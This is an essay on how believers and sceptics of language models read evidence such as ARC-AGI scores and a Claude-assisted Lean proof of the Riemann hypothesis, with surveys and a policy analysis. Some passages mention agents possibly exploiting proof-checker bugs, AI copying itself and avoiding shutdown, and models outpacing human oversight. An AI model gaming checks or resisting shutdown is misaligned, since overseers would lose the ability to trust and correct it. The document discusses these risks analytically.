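Realists complain that doubters drop each test once a machine passes it. Turing's imitation game, for example, was the popular standard for machine intelligence for decades, but when GPT-4.5 did better than real people at it in 2025, hardly anyone announced that machines could now think. In the Hacker News discussion, one user says he had always used the Turing test because he believed no machine could pass it, and that he will not change it now. Another replies that Turing never meant the test as a benchmark. Both could be sincere, but the second argument would have been more convincing 20 years ago, before machines could pass the test.

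ARC Prize has been open about replacing its tests. It describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target, and ARC Prize (2025) says that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Releasing a third version and planning a fourth are consistent with that position. But under this definition, when AGI arrives depends on how good test designers are at finding such tasks, as well as on what the machines can do.

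Gary Marcus treated failures at Tower of Hanoi as a severe blow to LLMs, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he says that success on ARC-AGI is impressive without being proof of AGI. He also feels vindicated because the model wrote itself compact symbolic notes about how each game worked, so once again a success hardly counts against his theory. He does predict, though, that models will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The Remote Labor Index is a reasonable test of that prediction, and so far it supports him, though less than it did a year ago.

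Believers also change which tests they count, usually by forgetting one they once considered impressive. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top tenth on the American bar exam. Eric Martínez later estimated that it was only about average among people who had passed, and much worse on the essays. By then, believers were mostly citing other tests. When Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI examined the test setup and found a real fault. When Astra did well on the adapted setup, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that Brockman was making a claim about history rather than reporting a measurement.

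OpenAI's own standard for AGI has also changed. Users in the Hacker News discussion quote Sam Altman describing AGI as something like an average person you could hire as a remote co-worker, and saying in 2023 that he wouldn't consider the mission complete if the system couldn't discover new physics. Freelance work matches the first description more closely than puzzle games do, and the best model was still failing on more than half the freelance projects two months after Brockman's welcome.

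According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Before then, people on both sides could estimate how likely a high score would be if the system is intelligent, and how likely if it isn't. If someone's two estimates are the same, the results would give them no reason to change their mind.

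## How each side read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Nobody could have leaked the answer to the Riemann hypothesis into a model's training data, because until November 2026 nobody had one. The hypothesis concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x. If each number t had a chance of 1/ln(t) of being prime, we would expect about Li(x) primes, where Li(x) is the sum of those chances. In one form, the hypothesis claims that the real count never strays far from this:

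|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x ln(x)

for some fixed number C and every x from 2 upwards. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,627. The gap is 129, while the square root of a million is 1,000.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. Every step of a Lean proof must follow by fixed rules from a few axioms or from earlier results, and a program called the kernel checks each step. The kernel cannot check whether the theorem as written in Lean means what people think it means, so people have to check that.

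On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They started from the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of proved mathematics, which number theorists had already vetted, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

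AI models had become good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel that year, so some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he never saw an agent do this unless someone had asked it to. He had nevertheless just built a checker that is mathematically proven, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof, and this checker accepted Alpöge's proof.

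In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he decided to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and found the right place in number theory to try them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. The argument needed a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of number-theoretic object into another, and Claude suggested how long to make it. His timeline runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

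### A parrot, a canary and a chess computer

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his 2026 post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* to mock the phrase "stochastic parrots", but so many readers scolded him for demeaning LLMs that he added a note about sarcasm on the internet. At dinner the night before, someone had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away. He had answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, since AI had already proved a weaker version with most of the same consequences.

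Aaronson's joke counts against the view that LLMs can only echo their training text, but not against Bender and Koller's argument about meaning. A Lean proof is correct because of its form alone, and checking it in the kernel requires no understanding of what a prime is. Someone who believes that LLMs have form without meaning can therefore accept the proof in full, but could not attribute its correctness to chance, as Bender did with LLMs' correct answers in 2024.

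In September, Bender and Alex Hanna mocked recent essays about "superhuman AI" in *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The episode came out before the proof, so we can't infer from it how either of them reads the proof.

Another critic, Stewartson (2026), suggests in *Mathocalypse* that the models found the proof by brute force, with swarms of chatbots trying endless combinations of known mathematics until one passed the checks. But Lean only rejects bad steps and doesn't generate good ones, and the possible sequences of steps multiply as quickly as the conversations in Ned Block's imaginary table, so no computer could try them all. The models may well have made a huge number of attempts, but they must also have been good at choosing what to attempt.

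Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, but the same production line might reach that level. In his best argument, Yudkowsky said that people had named this problem in advance, whereas the earlier famous problems that AI solved might simply have been the ones that were easy for it.

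He does not say who they were. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* does mention the Riemann hypothesis, as Kai Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, but in a story about an AI that turns the solar system into computer hardware to prove it. Bostrom was illustrating what a badly chosen goal could lead to, and Claude proved the hypothesis without causing any such disaster. Anyone who treats the proof as a warning should also have been slightly reassured by each earlier year without one.

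Kai Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right, but he also thinks the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even in AI research, which Yudkowsky expects to be next, results are harder to test than a proof. One of Sutherland's checkers got through all of Alpöge's proof in under half an hour, whereas it can take months to find out whether a new training method works in a very large model.

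Two days after the announcement, Marcus followed his praise for the proof with reasons not to make too much of it. An exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work. It also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

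Marcus is right about Lean and Mathlib, and right that Alpöge did far more than type in "solve Riemann". The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write programs and draft letters. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) instead compares the proof to the 37th move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which startled Go experts. Yates thinks that people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them at mathematics. That may also be premature, since Alpöge chose the approach.

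Marcus does commit himself on one point, arguing that AGI cannot have arrived because Alpöge would then not have been needed. He would lose that argument if a model settled another problem of this kind with no mathematician guiding it.

### Whether anyone has to understand a proof

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians, responded on the day of the announcement. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the association accuses AI companies of valuing technical validity over accountability and understanding. It argues that no human can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof or to understand it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct.

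The last claim predates the certification and now looks weak. Human referees miss errors too, and many people have repeated these checks with different programs. The complaint about responsibility is stronger. Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus repeated the figure. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000, most of it probably unnecessary. Other mathematicians have to clear that up.

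The association also fits badly into either camp. Like the critics, it dismisses the milestone as publicity. But a safety researcher could agree with most of its other views. It calls the programs "instruments of power", says that scientific power can lead to power that threatens human lives, and wants democratic oversight of companies trying to build superintelligence.

De Toffoli and Duede make a philosophical version of the complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They start from the idea that a proof is special because a reader can in principle check it herself, without taking anyone's word for the theorem. The proofs mathematicians write are full of gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation of why they work anyway is that somebody could fill in every gap and produce a complete formal proof, which makes the formal proof look like the ideal. Now that machines produce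 formal proofs nobody can follow, De Toffoli and Duede propose a different ideal, in which people must be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it.

This changes the standard just after a machine met the old one, but the change is made openly, and people wanted to understand proofs long before Claude existed. They had the same argument about the four-colour theorem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. A year before Alpöge's announcement, Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) debated whether AI-written mathematics should count as proof before software had certified it. One of them, Timothy Chow, asked what that would mean for decades of computer-assisted proofs.

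Some mathematicians had asked only that a proof be certified correct. One wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that she would never trust an LLM's proof she couldn't verify herself, but that proof assistants such as Lean could settle whether to trust it. Alpöge's proof meets that standard.

Much of this dispute disappears if we ban the word "proof", as Chalmers would suggest. Everyone could agree that the hypothesis follows from the axioms and that people have barely begun to understand why. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

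The remaining disagreement is about what mathematics is for. The mathematician Terence Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that the field should give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and thinks this will probably take years. But he rejects calls for AI companies to stop. In October the association condemned OpenAI for releasing hundreds of results at once, complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026) replied in *The Mathocalypse* that anyone may solve mathematical problems, even a hated corporation.

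A reading project was already studying the proof on the day of its release. Its paper *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 parts. Riemann's original version of the hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. The proof first establishes an upper limit on certain sums over primes. It then shows that a zero to the right of the line would break that limit, and a known symmetry of the function rules out zeros to the left. The last two stages use well-understood methods, so almost all the difficulty is in establishing the limit. "Empty triumph" is therefore too harsh a description of the outline, though it may be fair for the hardest part until someone can explain it.

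AI can help with this work, too. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent much of her career on a conjecture that OpenAI's October release settled. She found the paper too badly written to read without AI, so she had OpenAI's model piece together claims scattered throughout it. Whether that counts as understanding depends on what it means to understand a proof, which is also unsettled. Boston Review reported in June that some philosophers think it means reconstructing the plan behind the proof, while others think it means being able to carry out that kind of reasoning.

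A readable proof may also come from elsewhere. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a draft proof of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says it still has problems.

### The debunking that failed

On the day of the announcement, a woman on X claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. She repeated the claim after the certification and posted a paper of her own. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) traces how the claim spread. Four accounts, each with between about 170,000 and 264,000 followers, reposted one of her messages. The betting site Polymarket also mentioned her doubts, which may have shifted its odds. Singal writes that Marcus took her side and helped spread her claims.

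Doubt was reasonable on the first day, when even Aaronson was not completely sure. After 21 November, doubt was much harder to justify, because anyone who reposted the claim had to assume that several independent checkers were all wrong. Singal thinks some sceptics wanted a spectacular failure and did not look closely at the reported one. Enthusiasts also accept impressive results without looking closely, though this result was real.

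### Who had to revise anything

| Reader | Earlier position | Did the proof contradict it? | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Nobody should assume that a proof is years away | No | None |
| Yudkowsky | AI could become dangerously capable | No | None; he takes the proof as a warning |
| Marcus | Checkable methods will help mathematics more than other fields (2024) | No | None |
| Association for Human Mathematics | Mathematicians did not ask for AI's proofs (October 2026) | No, since this was an objection and not a forecast | None |
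| De Toffoli and Duede | Formal proof is widely regarded as the ideal | No, but it made them question the ideal | They propose a new one |

None of them had said that AI could not do this, so none had to take anything back, and the proof was a poor test of their beliefs. It was a much better test of people who had given dates or made comparisons. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to 2035. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) had called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", which is hard to maintain after November, even allowing for Alpöge's guidance. Claude also did badly, giving a 0.05 per cent chance of a proof within 40 days when someone asked it.

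The safety-minded mathematician Olle Häggström made a better prediction, saying at a seminar in September 2025 that he would bet on AI rather than a human to solve the problem. Less than a week after the proof was announced, a fellow researcher told him that AI still lacked real creativity because it had never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. The researcher has a point, since asking a great question is a different ability from answering one, but nearly every human mathematician would fail the same test.

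Singal changed his mind somewhat, but not because of the proof. He had criticised left-wing critics of AI in March, and by December he was "significantly less" sympathetic to people who see its progress as hype. He attributes this to using Claude every day and watching it improve.

The proof led people betting money on a prediction market to raise the odds that someone would settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, before 2028. The odds rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 within about a week. To justify that change, a trader would have to think the Riemann proof at least 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be settled before 2028 as if it won't. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, thought that 5 per cent had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

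## Why the belief behaves like a deep commitment

The Riemann proof was only one event, but many people on each side have held much the same view of LLMs since about 2020, even though the systems have changed enormously. Political scientists have seen similar stubbornness in disputes over water, land and wolves. In the 1980s Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed a theory of such disputes, called the advocacy coalition framework.

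### Three layers of belief

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith assumed that nobody can take in everything about a complicated policy, so people filter new information through what they already believe. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about values and the nature of things, such as whether people are basically selfish. They apply to all areas of policy and hardly ever change. The political scientist Paul Cairney, quoted in Hudson's *deep core beliefs*, compares such a change to a religious conversion. Policy core beliefs are about a single policy area, including how serious a problem is and what causes it, and they change slowly. Secondary beliefs are about details, such as the wording of a rule, and people revise them fairly easily.

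An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. Sabatier expected members facing contrary evidence to give up secondary beliefs before admitting any weakness in their policy core beliefs. A campaigner against overfishing, for example, may concede that one quota was too strict without doubting that overfishing is a serious problem.

In theory, opponents learn most from each other when the conflict is moderate, because they ignore each other if it is too mild and only defend themselves if it is too bitter. It also helps if they meet in a forum with professional norms that is too prestigious to skip, and if everyone accepts the same data. Research supports this only in part. Weible and Nohrstedt report that learning within a coalition tends to reinforce members' existing beliefs, and that the evidence on learning between coalitions is mixed.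 In one study, opponents even revised policy core beliefs, which the theory had not predicted.

Sabatier also described a "devil shift", in which people come to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. One reason is that people remember losses better than wins, so the other side always seems to be winning. Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020), in *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management*, looked for this among people who help decide how Sweden manages its wolves, bears and other large predators. They compared how powerful each coalition considered itself with how powerful its opponents considered it. The exaggeration was greater when they grouped people by shared beliefs than by shared identity. Sitting on the same regional committees did not reduce it over time.

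### Where a belief about LLMs fits

A belief about LLMs concerns one technology, so it cannot be a deep core belief in Sabatier's sense. It looks more like a policy core belief, because it affects how serious a problem or opportunity someone thinks AI is. But it rests on deeper convictions. People who think a mind is simply what a brain does will find it easier to accept that a machine could have one than people who think language exists only between people who mean things to each other. The belief also depends on whether someone feels that a thinking machine would make human beings worth less, and whether they expect companies to tell the truth.

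One survey gives a hint of these deeper convictions. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which of a range of living things and machines they considered intelligent. LLMs ranked between ants and amoebas, and every living thing except the amoeba ranked above every machine. Many of the researchers may feel that intelligence belongs to living things. A more ordinary explanation is that ants cope well with new surroundings, and most of the researchers counted adaptability as part of intelligence.

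Political scientists who apply Sabatier's framework to AI have mostly sorted people by their attitude to regulation. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, grouped submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI by their positions on matters such as innovation, precaution and oversight. Research on American policy under President Biden likewise separated people who wanted minimal rules from those who wanted strict ones. If a critic and a safety researcher both want strict rules, this method would put them in the same coalition, even if one thinks the technology is a con and the other thinks it could kill everyone. These studies therefore can't show whether beliefs about LLMs' abilities hold coalitions together. The European submissions were also written the year GPT-3 was released, when few respondents can have had a settled view of LLMs.

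The dispute is also young for this kind of analysis. Weible and Nohrstedt recommend studying a policy area for ten years or more, and Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) suggest that people's policy beliefs are probably not yet well established when an issue is new. If people's beliefs about LLMs are as firm as they look, those beliefs probably come from older convictions.

### What researchers told the surveys

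Before ChatGPT was released, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had recently published in natural language processing (NLP), the field of getting computers to handle language. Two years later, a survey by Højer and colleagues covered more fields. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran another survey for a 2025 report on the future of AI research.

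| Survey | Who answered | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, May–June 2022 | 327 NLP authors | Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% |
| Højer and colleagues, November 2024–January 2025 | 303 researchers | Current LLM-based systems are intelligent | 29% |
| Højer and colleagues, same survey | The same 303 | Future systems based on similar technology will be intelligent | 40% |
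| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics | Scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | 76% |

The NLP authors were split almost evenly and predicted this well, guessing on average that 49 per cent would agree. But 58 per cent of men agreed, compared with 37 per cent of women, and 61 per cent of people in the United States agreed, compared with 31 per cent in Europe. These gaps are hard to explain if everyone was judging the same evidence. They don't prove that deep convictions were responsible, though, because people in different places also study different problems and learn from different teachers.

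Michael and colleagues also found something like a devil shift. Respondents guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues thought bigger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent thought so. Someone who opposed this view would have thought she had far more opponents than she did.

In the later survey, only about a third of researchers listed understanding among the things that current systems lack. Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change from the even split of 2022. That seems doubtful, because the earlier question was about what a text-only model could achieve in principle, and because leaving a box blank doesn't necessarily mean that a respondent thinks LLMs understand. Nearly half of the respondents, for example, did not list a body among the things that systems like ChatGPT lack.

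Severin Field's 2025 survey found AI experts divided over whether AI is a controllable tool, and suggests that some of the disagreement comes from not knowing the other side's arguments. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas, but those who were already worried may have read more about them.

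### True by definition

Better answers from a text-only model are not evidence of understanding for anyone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence protects the realist view in a similar way, because no discovery about how a program works internally could count against it. But realists also expect more computing power and training to keep adding abilities, and they could turn out to be wrong about that.

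Differing definitions of intelligence seem to explain only part of the disagreement among researchers. Højer and colleagues asked researchers to choose criteria for intelligence from a list, and more than 80 per cent chose generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. People in different fields and at different career stages mostly picked the same criteria, but they still disagreed about LLMs. About 86 per cent of computational linguists declined to call current systems intelligent, compared with about 55 per cent of cognitive scientists. Some respondents may have meant different things by "reasoning", which a checklist would not show.

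### What else would have to change

People may also keep a belief because giving it up would mean giving up others. Michael and colleagues measured how strongly answers were correlated, on a scale from −1 to 1. NLP authors who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI (0.42). They were less likely to think that the field would need linguistic theory to solve some of its important problems (−0.38) or that it paid too much attention to scale (−0.35). A linguist who comes to think that LLMs can understand language may therefore also have to accept that engineers need linguistics less than she thought.

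These correlations are fairly weak. Squaring 0.42 gives about 0.18, so one answer accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The belief's correlations with distrust of private companies and with support for regulation were too weak to appear among the 20 strongest that Michael and colleagues list, the weakest of which is 0.28. At least among researchers in 2022, views on whether models could understand language did not predict politics well.

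If LLMs turned out to be intelligent, critics would have to stop calling the technology a con, but they could keep most of their agenda. Realists have more to lose. If the abilities were an illusion, many safety researchers would have spent years on the wrong problem, and accelerationists would not get the cures and tutors they expect. Some, like Yudkowsky, who was worried long before there were LLMs, could transfer their hopes or fears to another kind of AI, but this would be harder for someone who joined the field because of ChatGPT.

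### The left and "autocomplete"

In February 2026, the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that much of the intellectual left had convinced itself that LLMs are just autocomplete. He quoted versions of this claim from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books*, *n+1*, the novelist Cory Doctorow and a social media post with more than 70,000 likes. Kagan-Kans traced the idea to Bender. He thought she knew she was taking a philosophical position, but that most people who repeat her phrase believe they are describing what the technology can do.

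Kagan-Kans compared the claim that a model "only predicts the next word" to an argument conservatives used to make about the climate. They pointed out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, which sounds like too little to matter until one learns how it absorbs infrared radiation. Predicting the next word sounds equally harmless to someone who hasn't considered what good prediction requires. In both cases, he wrote, people treat a description of a mechanism as proof that its effects must be small.

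He is right about that inference, but the comparison is unfair in another way. People who deny climate change reject what nearly all climate scientists think. A left-wing writer who denied in early 2025 that LLMs were intelligent agreed with 71 per cent of the researchers in Højer's survey. Far fewer experts would have agreed with her if she had said that AI would never become important. Even in 2022, 73 per cent of the NLP authors thought automation through AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

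Kagan-Kans also found it odd that the left portrays technology executives both as villains out to take everyone's jobs and as fools whose products can't do those jobs. This would be half a devil shift, since it attributes malice to the executives but not power. The two beliefs are compatible, though, because a manager can replace a good translator with software that translates badly, which is roughly what Doctorow expects to happen.

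Gita Jackson replied in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* that next-token prediction "is still exactly as simple as it sounds", however many times a computer repeats it. This is the weakest part of the reply, because every computer program, including those that beat chess champions, consists of simple steps. Jackson's doubt comes mainly from distrust of Silicon Valley. Jackson once believed its promises, then watched companies such as Uber take over an industry and leave people working more, and now asks who benefits from each new claim. That is a good reason to doubt a company's announcement, but a much weaker reason to doubt a result that outsiders have checked.

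This kind of distrust also has a recent history. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who does not share the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the technology industry had spent the decade before LLMs promoting cryptocurrencies, which he considered useless for producing anything. Someone who correctly dismissed cryptocurrencies could easily expect to be right again about LLMs. Many investors could make the opposite mistake, because the internet's success taught them that people who doubt a new technology end up looking foolish.

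The journalist Brian Merchant disputed the charge that the left was missing out. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, he pointed to polls in which more Americans are worried than enthusiastic about AI, to successful campaigns against data centres, and to public support for the Hollywood writers and actors who went on strike in 2023. He also wondered whether people accuse the left of ignorance because they want to change the terms of the debate. But Merchant does not think AI is useless. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, he said there was little dispute that it can write code.

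Catherine Bracy, of the campaign group TechEquity, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. In *The Critics are Right*, she confirms that the dismissive view is widespread among left-wing people who work on AI policy, and argues that whether the view is right doesn't matter politically, because AI is already changing society. Her group leads a coalition of more than 40 organisations in California that assumes AI will have large effects. Merchant's and Bracy's positions are good evidence that the left's policy agenda does not depend on denying what LLMs can do.

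Garrison Lovely, who wrote about the risk of extinction from AI for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, complained in *My Cover Story in Jacobin on AI, Capitalism, and the X-Risk* that most of the left was not seriously engaging with AI. Left-wing politics and belief in AI's abilities are clearly compatible, but expressing that belief can draw hostility in some circles. When Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he would post less on Bluesky because discussing AI there was so fraught, a left-wing journalist suggested chasing him off the earth as well. People who see such replies may keep quiet, which makes their group look more united than it is.

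*Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) suggests that emotion can also attach people to a coalition before they share its views. Jackson's disappointment with Silicon Valley fits this well. So might the excitement of someone who uses a coding agent for the first time and then looks for people who will explain it.

Realists have their own group loyalties. In their circles, people gain respect for having believed in AI early, and employees of the leading laboratories often own shares that will be worth much more if the believers are right. Højer and colleagues found that researchers who aim to build intelligent technology were more likely to call LLMs intelligent, while those who study technology's place in society were more likely to strongly disagree. Both links were modest, and a researcher's belief could be either a cause or a result of the work she chose.

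### Who left for industry

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that researchers who expect fast progress have tended to move to companies, partly because companies have the computing power. This can divide universities from industry even if nobody is stubborn. Suppose 100 university researchers are split evenly between people who believe in LLMs and people who doubt them. If 30 believers and ten doubters leave for industry, believers make up 75 per cent of the industry group and 33 per cent of those who stay. A journalist who calls only universities will then hear mostly doubt, although nobody has changed their mind.

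Each group then has less contact with the other, and academic publishing makes the separation worse. Mowshowitz told Kagan-Kans that papers on AI are out of date by the time they appear because peer review is so slow. Kagan-Kans suspects that the split has made industry too optimistic and universities too sceptical. This fits Todd's review of forecasts, in which company leaders expected slightly too much and AI experts too little.

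The surveys offer less support. In the 2022 survey, 82 per cent of academics said that private firms had too much influence, compared with 58 per cent of people in industry. But among the ten strongest links that Michael and colleagues found between people's circumstances and their answers, employer appeared only for questions about company influence and learning from other disciplines. Living in the United States was a better predictor of whether someone thought that models could understand language. The sorting may have happened mostly after 2022, or the people in industry who publish at academic conferences may be unusual. There are also well-known exceptions, such as LeCun, who doubted LLMs for years while working at Meta.

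If researchers have sorted themselves in this way, the surveys are less representative than they seem. In Højer's survey, 240 of the 303 respondents worked or studied in academia and 59 worked in industry. The figure of 29 per cent therefore mainly reflects academic opinion, and a survey of the leading laboratories might produce a very different result.

Opinions in that survey also differed by career stage. About 56 per cent of the students and 48 per cent of the postdocs called LLMs intelligent, while 77 per cent of senior researchers did not. Senior researchers may be defending the ideas on which they built their careers, or they may have seen more fashions come and go. Believers who staked their careers on scaling in 2020 also have early commitments to defend.

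### An experiment in arguing

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment that met several of Sabatier's conditions for learning. It brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 sceptics, most of them experienced forecasters. The two groups spent about two months reading each other's arguments, discussing them and looking for events that would change their minds. The institute published the results in 2024.

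The worried group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer together. The best question was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

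This looks like strong evidence of deep commitment, though not to a view of AI's abilities. Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs. The sceptics put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40. The experiment included nobody who thought AI was a marketing term, so it does not show how Bender and Yudkowsky would get on. It does suggest that people can agree about the technology and still disagree about danger for much deeper reasons.

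### People who changed their minds

Some people have changed their view of LLMs quickly. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued for decades that computers were nowhere near human thought. In 2022 he published some nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. A year later, after GPT-4 came out, he said in an interview that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he was terrified AI might soon eclipse humanity.

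Hofstadter's change of mind is about as close to a religious conversion as this dispute offers, but he kept his values. He still thought human minds were precious, which is why the prospect upset him so much. That summer he complained in *The Atlantic* about an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, already believed in the technology, but he had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people. In 2023 he gave up that estimate and left Google to speak freely about the danger. One reason he changed his mind was that many copies of a digital model can share whatever any one of them learns, which brains cannot do. In Sabatier's terms, he revised a policy core belief about how serious the problem was because of a technical argument.

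Smaller revisions are more common, and they mostly follow the pattern Sabatier expected, in which people give up a detail and keep the main belief. Bender's concession in 2026 about models trained on images did not change her definition of meaning. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his forecasts back by a few years, but he still expected superhuman AI. A sensible person would also keep the main belief if the evidence bore only on the detail.

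Politicians on the left seem to have moved faster than the left's intellectuals. Kagan-Kans contrasts the magazines with Senator Bernie Sanders, who was by then warning urgently about AI. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, told Kagan-Kans that voters now approach him worried about what AI can do, rather than dismissing it. Hearing this every week gives politicians a reason to change their minds, one that magazine contributors don't have.

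If using the tools changes minds, as daily use of Claude changed Singal's, people who refuse them on principle will keep their doubts longer. Kagan-Kans cites a survey in which 44 per cent of Republican political consultants used AI daily for work, compared with 28 per cent of Democratic ones, so experience with the tools may already differ by party. Critics can answer that daily use also won over the people who confided in ELIZA. Conversation can mislead people in this way, but Hofstadter, who was writing about the "ELIZA effect" in the 1990s, knew that and still changed his mind.

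## What the divide does to alliances and policy

People who disagree about whether LLMs are intelligent can still support the same law. A critic and a safety researcher may both want AI companies to pay for the damage their products cause, the critic because she thinks the products are shoddy and the researcher because he thinks the next model will be dangerous. Other laws make sense only to someone who thinks the models' abilities are real. A limit on how much AI research AI may run by itself, for example, would be pointless if AI couldn't do research.

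### Which measures depend on the belief

| Measure | A critic's reason | A safety researcher's reason | Does it depend on believing in the abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for damage | A company should not be able to blame its software | Companies in a race take fewer risks if they have to pay for them | No |
| Incident reporting | The public learns how often products fail | Small losses of control give warning of larger ones | No |
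| Independent audits | Auditors can check sales claims and look for bias | Auditors can check for dangerous abilities and weak containment | No, though each side would look for different things |
| Labour protections | Managers replace good workers with bad software | AI may soon do many jobs well | No |
| Capability thresholds (stricter rules once a model can do something dangerous) | Little, since models would seldom reach the threshold and companies could boast when one did | A model that can break into networks needs tighter security | Yes |
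| A pause in training stronger models | Little, except as a way to limit energy use or other present harms | People need time to learn how to control the models | Mostly |
| Limits on AI-run AI research | None, if AI cannot do the research | Models that improve their successors could outpace human oversight | Yes |

The table leaves out accelerationists, who oppose most of these measures, and Marcus, who wants a pause although he doubts that LLMs lead to AGI.

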